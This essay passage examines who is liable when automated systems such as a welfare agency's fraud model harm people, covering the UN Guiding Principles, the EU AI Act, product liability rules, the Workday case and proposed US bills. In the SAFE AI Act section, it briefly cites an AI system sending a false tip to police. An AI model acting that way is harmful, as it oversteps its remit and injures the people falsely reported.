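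Companies that are only linked to a harm must use whatever *leverage* they have, meaning their ability to change what the other party does. The software company has a lot of leverage, since it can change the model or refuse to renew the contract. The maker of the general model can write conditions into its licence but may not know that the agency exists. Under the Principles, a company should also consider whether ending the relationship would harm people. If the software also pays the month's other 99,000 claims, switching it off would hurt far more households than the wrong flags do.

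The scheme's main weakness is that companies classify their own involvement in a harm, and no court checks the classification. B-Tech's *Access to remedy and the technology sector* notes that the level of involvement affects how far a company should provide or cooperate in a remedy, which gives every company a reason to describe itself as only linked to the harm. A 2024 EU directive requires the largest companies to carry out due diligence, but it mainly concerns their suppliers and does not generally cover what customers do with a product.

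### What buyers of AI should do

*Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) (A/HRC/59/53), a report by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, applies the Principles to states and companies that buy AI systems without developing them. The Working Group's members are independent experts, and the report is not binding. They drew on more than 75 written submissions and found that many companies had barely begun to identify how the AI they bought might affect human rights. Public buyers depend on sellers who know much more than they do, and have little time to question the sellers' claims.

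The experts also found that firms try to pass responsibility to others in the chain. When the Spanish data protection authority fined the national football league over biometric checks at stadiums, the league replied that it was not the one processing the data. A welfare agency could likewise argue that its software company was processing the data.

Much of the report's advice concerns the time of purchase, when a buyer has the most influence. Chile's standard tender documents, for example, include requests for statistical fairness measures and an analysis of bias. A single agency may be too small a customer to get these from a large developer, so the report recommends that buyers act together. It also recommends creating a public register of AI systems used in the public and private sectors, and notifying people before a system affects them.

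The recommendation that matters most to claimants is that states shift the burden of proof for AI-related harm to companies and public authorities. Under Robodebt, the government did the opposite by making people disprove debts it had estimated. If the burden shifted, the welfare agency would have to justify suspending benefits with evidence it already holds or could get from its supplier.

The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights is more reserved about human intervention than many campaigners. It wants human oversight as a safeguard, and participants in its consultations repeatedly favoured letting users ask for human review, but it considers some automated decisions undesirable even with oversight. A bill in the Philippines would let people choose a human alternative and obtain prompt human intervention when a system fails, but the Working Group remarks that this does not necessarily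 ensure accountability. This caution is right, because correcting a claimant's payment does not establish who should compensate the claimant for an eviction caused by the error.

The report covers little about developers because it excludes the development of AI. The agency would learn a good deal from it about buying a fraud model, but the software company would learn much less about building one.

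### Three ways to cover private companies in a treaty

The Council of Europe's AI convention applies to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. That would cover a contractor running a public agency's benefits system, but not a bank deciding on loans. For other private actors, Article 3 requires each state to address the risks, and to declare whether it will apply the convention's rules to them or take "other appropriate measures". The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights reads this as leaving states to decide how far to cover private actors, "if at all". That slightly overstates their discretion, because a state that did nothing would breach the duty to address the risks. However, the duty is vague enough that a state could do very little.

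The three declarations made to the Council of Europe by October 2026 differ considerably:

- **Norway** will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, without qualification.
- **Ukraine** will take other appropriate measures, which it does not describe.
- **The European Union** will apply the principles and obligations through its AI Act, and adds that other EU laws may contribute.

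Norway's version offers the most to a person rejected by a bank's model, because the treaty's guarantees on information, complaints and procedural safeguards would apply to the bank's system. The EU's version offers the protections in the AI Act, so a gap in the Act would also be a gap in how the EU carries out the treaty. Ukraine's version cannot be assessed until Ukraine passes a law. Only the EU has ratified the treaty, and it relies on the AI Act, whose main duties for systems of this kind start in December 2027.

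### Provider and deployer in the AI Act

The EU AI Act divides duties between a system's provider and its deployer, here the software company and the welfare agency. For high-risk systems, the provider has more duties. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, check its training data, test its accuracy, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and the means for human oversight, and have the system assessed before sale. After sale, it must monitor the system and correct faults.

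The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, use suitable input data, assign competent overseers, keep the logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it sees a serious risk. It must tell people when a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, and explain the system's role in a decision if someone asks. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using a system.

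This division makes it harder for either side to plead ignorance. The software company has to state the model's accuracy in the instructions, so the welfare agency could not later say that nobody had told it. The choice of figure matters, however, because an error rate measured over all claims would not alarm a manager about to stop payments.

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider, and takes over the provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. If the agency bought a tool that spots suspicious refund requests for online shops and used it to stop benefits, the agency would be the provider. The rule is sensible because the tool's developer would not have tested it on people claiming benefits.

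The original developer must then cooperate and hand over the information the new provider needs, unless it clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A line in the terms of sale can release the company that understands the system best. Makers of general-purpose models must separately give documentation to firms that build on them, with an exception for some open models. The software company in the example should therefore have at least some information about the model underlying its own system.

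Companies that breach these duties can face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined, so the software company might pay while the agency pays nothing. The money does not go to claimants, because the Act lets them complain to a regulator but gives them no right to compensation.

### Compensation for defective software

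Liability law governs compensation, and the EU has just changed its rules. The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules it replaces made manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even without fault, but it was unclear whether software counted as a product. The new directive covers software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, but exempts free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially.

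The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. With a machine-learning model this could be hopeless, since the evidence is on the company's servers. Under the directive, if the claimant presents enough to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent that kind of damage. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

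Some of these rules also address Matthias's argument that nobody could fairly be held responsible for machines that keep learning after they are sold. When assessing a defect, a court must consider the product's ability to keep learning, and a company remains liable for defects that arise from software under its control. The maker of the robot dog in Matthias's example would probably have to compensate the child the dog ran into. The company can still defend itself by showing that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove that defence.

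The directive is of little use for most automated decisions, though, because it covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and loss of private data. Lost income, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not count on their own. A claimant who could show that the suspension caused a diagnosed depression might have a case against the software company, but the rest of the 400 would not.

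In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presumed that a company's breach of duty led to the harmful output. The directive would have covered any damage that national law recognises. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Fault-based claims therefore remain subject to national rules, which differ between countries.

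The General Data Protection Regulation fills part of the gap. Under Article 82, anyone who suffers damage from a breach can claim compensation, including for lost money and distress, and an organisation that breached the rules must prove that it was not responsible. If the welfare agency's suspensions violated Article 22, Article 82 is probably the claimants' best route to compensation under EU law.

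### American cases and bills

American courts have approached the same question through employment law. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday and was rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, not the employers. Workday replied that it sells software and that its customers do the hiring.

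In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the main claims to continue. Discrimination law covers an employer's agents, and Mobley alleged that employers had given Workday the job of rejecting applicants, which their own staff used to do. The judge saw no reason to treat a software decision-maker differently from a human one. In May 2025 she let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40. These rulings settled who can be sued but did not decide whether the software discriminated.

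Like the EU Court of Justice in the SCHUFA case, the judge in the Workday case did not let a supplier escape the law by arguing that its customers made the decisions. One advantage of the American route is that a single claim against Workday can cover rejections by many employers. But it works only where a statute covers agents, so it would not help someone who lost a welfare benefit because a system wrongly flagged them, unless the errors correlated with race, age or another protected characteristic.

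Members of Congress have proposed broader rules, none of which is law. The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft with one Republican and two Democratic sponsors, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). This liability fits the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police, because it would not require finding an employee who knew about the tip. It fits a fraud score less well, because a wrong flag is the ordinary output of a model working as its buyer wanted. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

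Other proposals concern products in general. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Under a more detailed draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, developers could be liable without fault, and for financial harm as well as injury, which is wider than the EU directive, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). Customers who substantially modified a product or deliberately misused it would count as developers, much as under Article 25 of the AI Act.

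The RISE Act would move in the opposite direction by shielding developers from lawsuits if they published their evaluation methods, known failures and system instructions, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. Developers would lose the shield if they acted recklessly or failed to update the documents within 30 days. A doctor who misread an AI-generated treatment plan would remain liable to the patient. The bill would give professionals better information about the tools they use, but it would also leave them liable for errors that started with the developer, which is the arrangement Elish criticised.

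### When a designer answers personally

All these rules put liability on organisations, although individuals make the choices that produce the harm. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* describes a proposal by the communication scholar Martin Hilbert to trace those choices through five layers: the objective set for the system, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions, and the care taken after launch. In the welfare example, somebody set the model's objective to catch as much fraud as possible, with too small a penalty for flagging honest people. Somebody accepted training labels from investigators who had scrutinised foreigners most, and somebody designed a screen that shows the caseworker a flag but no evidence.

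Designers have gone to prison for software they helped build. In 2017 an American court sentenced James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer, to 40 months for his part in developing code that detected emissions tests and made diesel cars run more cleanly during them. Liang knew what the code was for, and records connected him to it. By contrast, a jury in 2022 acquitted Mark Forkner, a Boeing pilot accused of misleading regulators about the flight-control software involved in two 737 MAX crashes. Boeing had agreed a year earlier to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge over the same matter.

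Most designers of decision systems are much further from criminal guilt than Liang was. The person who chose the training labels meant no harm, probably never learned how the agency used the model, and worked on a product that dozens of colleagues also changed. Victims rarely have a reason to sue such a person, because employers are generally liable for what their staff do at work and have more money. Professional discipline is also usually unavailable, because in most countries software developers, unlike doctors, don't need a licence that they could lose.

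Holding a junior engineer responsible for the welfare agency's suspensions of benefits would repeat the mistake of blaming the caseworker. The case for holding senior people responsible is stronger, because they decide what to build or buy and can refuse to release it. Under the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should assign responsibility for addressing human rights effects to the appropriate level and function, but the Principles impose no penalty on companies that fail to do so.

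Under British banking law, banks must name a senior manager for each main area of the business, and regulators can fine that manager for failing to take reasonable steps. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many were locked out of their accounts. The regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 in 2023 because he had not done enough to check that the supplier was ready. He was fined even though he had not written the software and nobody accused him of wanting it to fail. A similar rule for welfare agencies and their suppliers would give the people who approve a fraud model a personal reason to ask how many of its flags are wrong.

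### Many hands, secrets and contracts

Companies object that too many people contribute to an AI system for any one of them to answer for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, writing about government officials. It makes assigning blame seriously difficult, but it is a much smaller obstacle to compensation, because the law can make each contributor liable for the whole loss and let them divide it afterwards. The revised Product Liability Directive does this for companies liable for the same damage, and the Blackburn draft would too. A claimant with €10,000 of damage could recover all of it from the software company, which could then seek reimbursement from the maker of the general model.

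The method applies only to parties who are liable, so it does not cover the maker of a general model that had no defect. It can also leave a small firm paying for a larger one's mistake. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes an American bill, the AI LEAD Act, under which a deployer may be liable in the developer's place if the developer is abroad or bankrupt. This would give the welfare agency a good reason to check its supplier's finances and location before signing a contract.

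Developers also argue that explaining a model would reveal trade secrets, and that publishing a fraud model's indicators would help fraudsters avoid them. Both arguments have some force against full publication, but much less against disclosure to a judge or an auditor who must keep the information confidential. The EU Court of Justice took this approach to the credit assessment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights goes further, wanting algorithmic transparency to take precedence over trade secrets, especially where the risk to human rights is high. Buyers can secure much of this transparency without new legislation by refusing to buy systems they may not inspect. However, disclosure in court helps only those who sue, and most of the 400 do not know that a model flagged them.

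Companies can also avoid responsibility more subtly, through contracts. A large developer can require its customers to accept all liability, and they can impose the same terms on their own customers, until the risk reaches whoever has the least bargaining power. The revised directive prevents companies from using a contract to exclude their liability to the injured person. The AI LEAD Act would also void clauses between developer and deployer that unreasonably limit liability. The second rule matters because a contract can leave the injured person's rights intact and still determine who ultimately bears the cost. If the welfare agency always bears it, the software company has less reason to reduce wrong flags.

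### Whether human rights law can restrain companies

A more basic doubt is whether human rights law is the right tool. Su (2022), in *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance*, sees advantages in it. Courts and campaigners have spent decades working out what terms such as equality mean, whereas a company can define "fairness" in its ethics code however it likes. Human rights law also addresses states and companies in one framework. But Su identifies three weaknesses.

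International human rights law is hard to enforce against companies. Where national courts are weak, Su writes, victims of a foreign technology company may have no recourse except public opinion. States have been negotiating a binding treaty on business and human rights since 2014. National courts can sometimes step in. In 2020, in a case Su mentions, Canada's Supreme Court let Eritrean workers sue Nevsun, a Canadian mining company, over alleged forced labour and torture at a mine in Eritrea. The majority refused to assume that customary international law never binds companies. Nevsun later settled, so no court decided the question.

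Su's second point is that human rights cases usually concern individuals and can leave the wider system unchanged. All 400 claimants could win their appeals while the agency kept using the model and the company sold it to ten more agencies. This is true of many cases, but it is not inevitable. The Dutch court that ruled on SyRI struck down the legislation behind the whole system, and Su notes that the European Court of Human Rights has required states to change their institutions.

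Her third concern, that companies will adopt human rights language without changing what they do, is the most relevant to due diligence. Nevsun had a human rights policy based on the Guiding Principles, and in 2015 an outside auditor judged the risk of child labour at its mine to be remote. A company can even use an assessment as a defence when somebody complains. The software company could assess its fraud model every year and publish the results while four in ten of the model's flags were still wrong.

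The commentary to the Guiding Principles addresses part of this problem by stating that companies should not assume that due diligence will by itself "fully absolve them from liability". Measuring something that paperwork cannot improve would protect people better. If the agency's contract required an independent check of a random sample of flags each quarter, and made the software company pay when too many were wrong, the company could meet those terms only by flagging fewer honest people. The obligation would come from contract law, but human rights law would still supply the reason for counting honest people wrongly flagged as well as the money saved.
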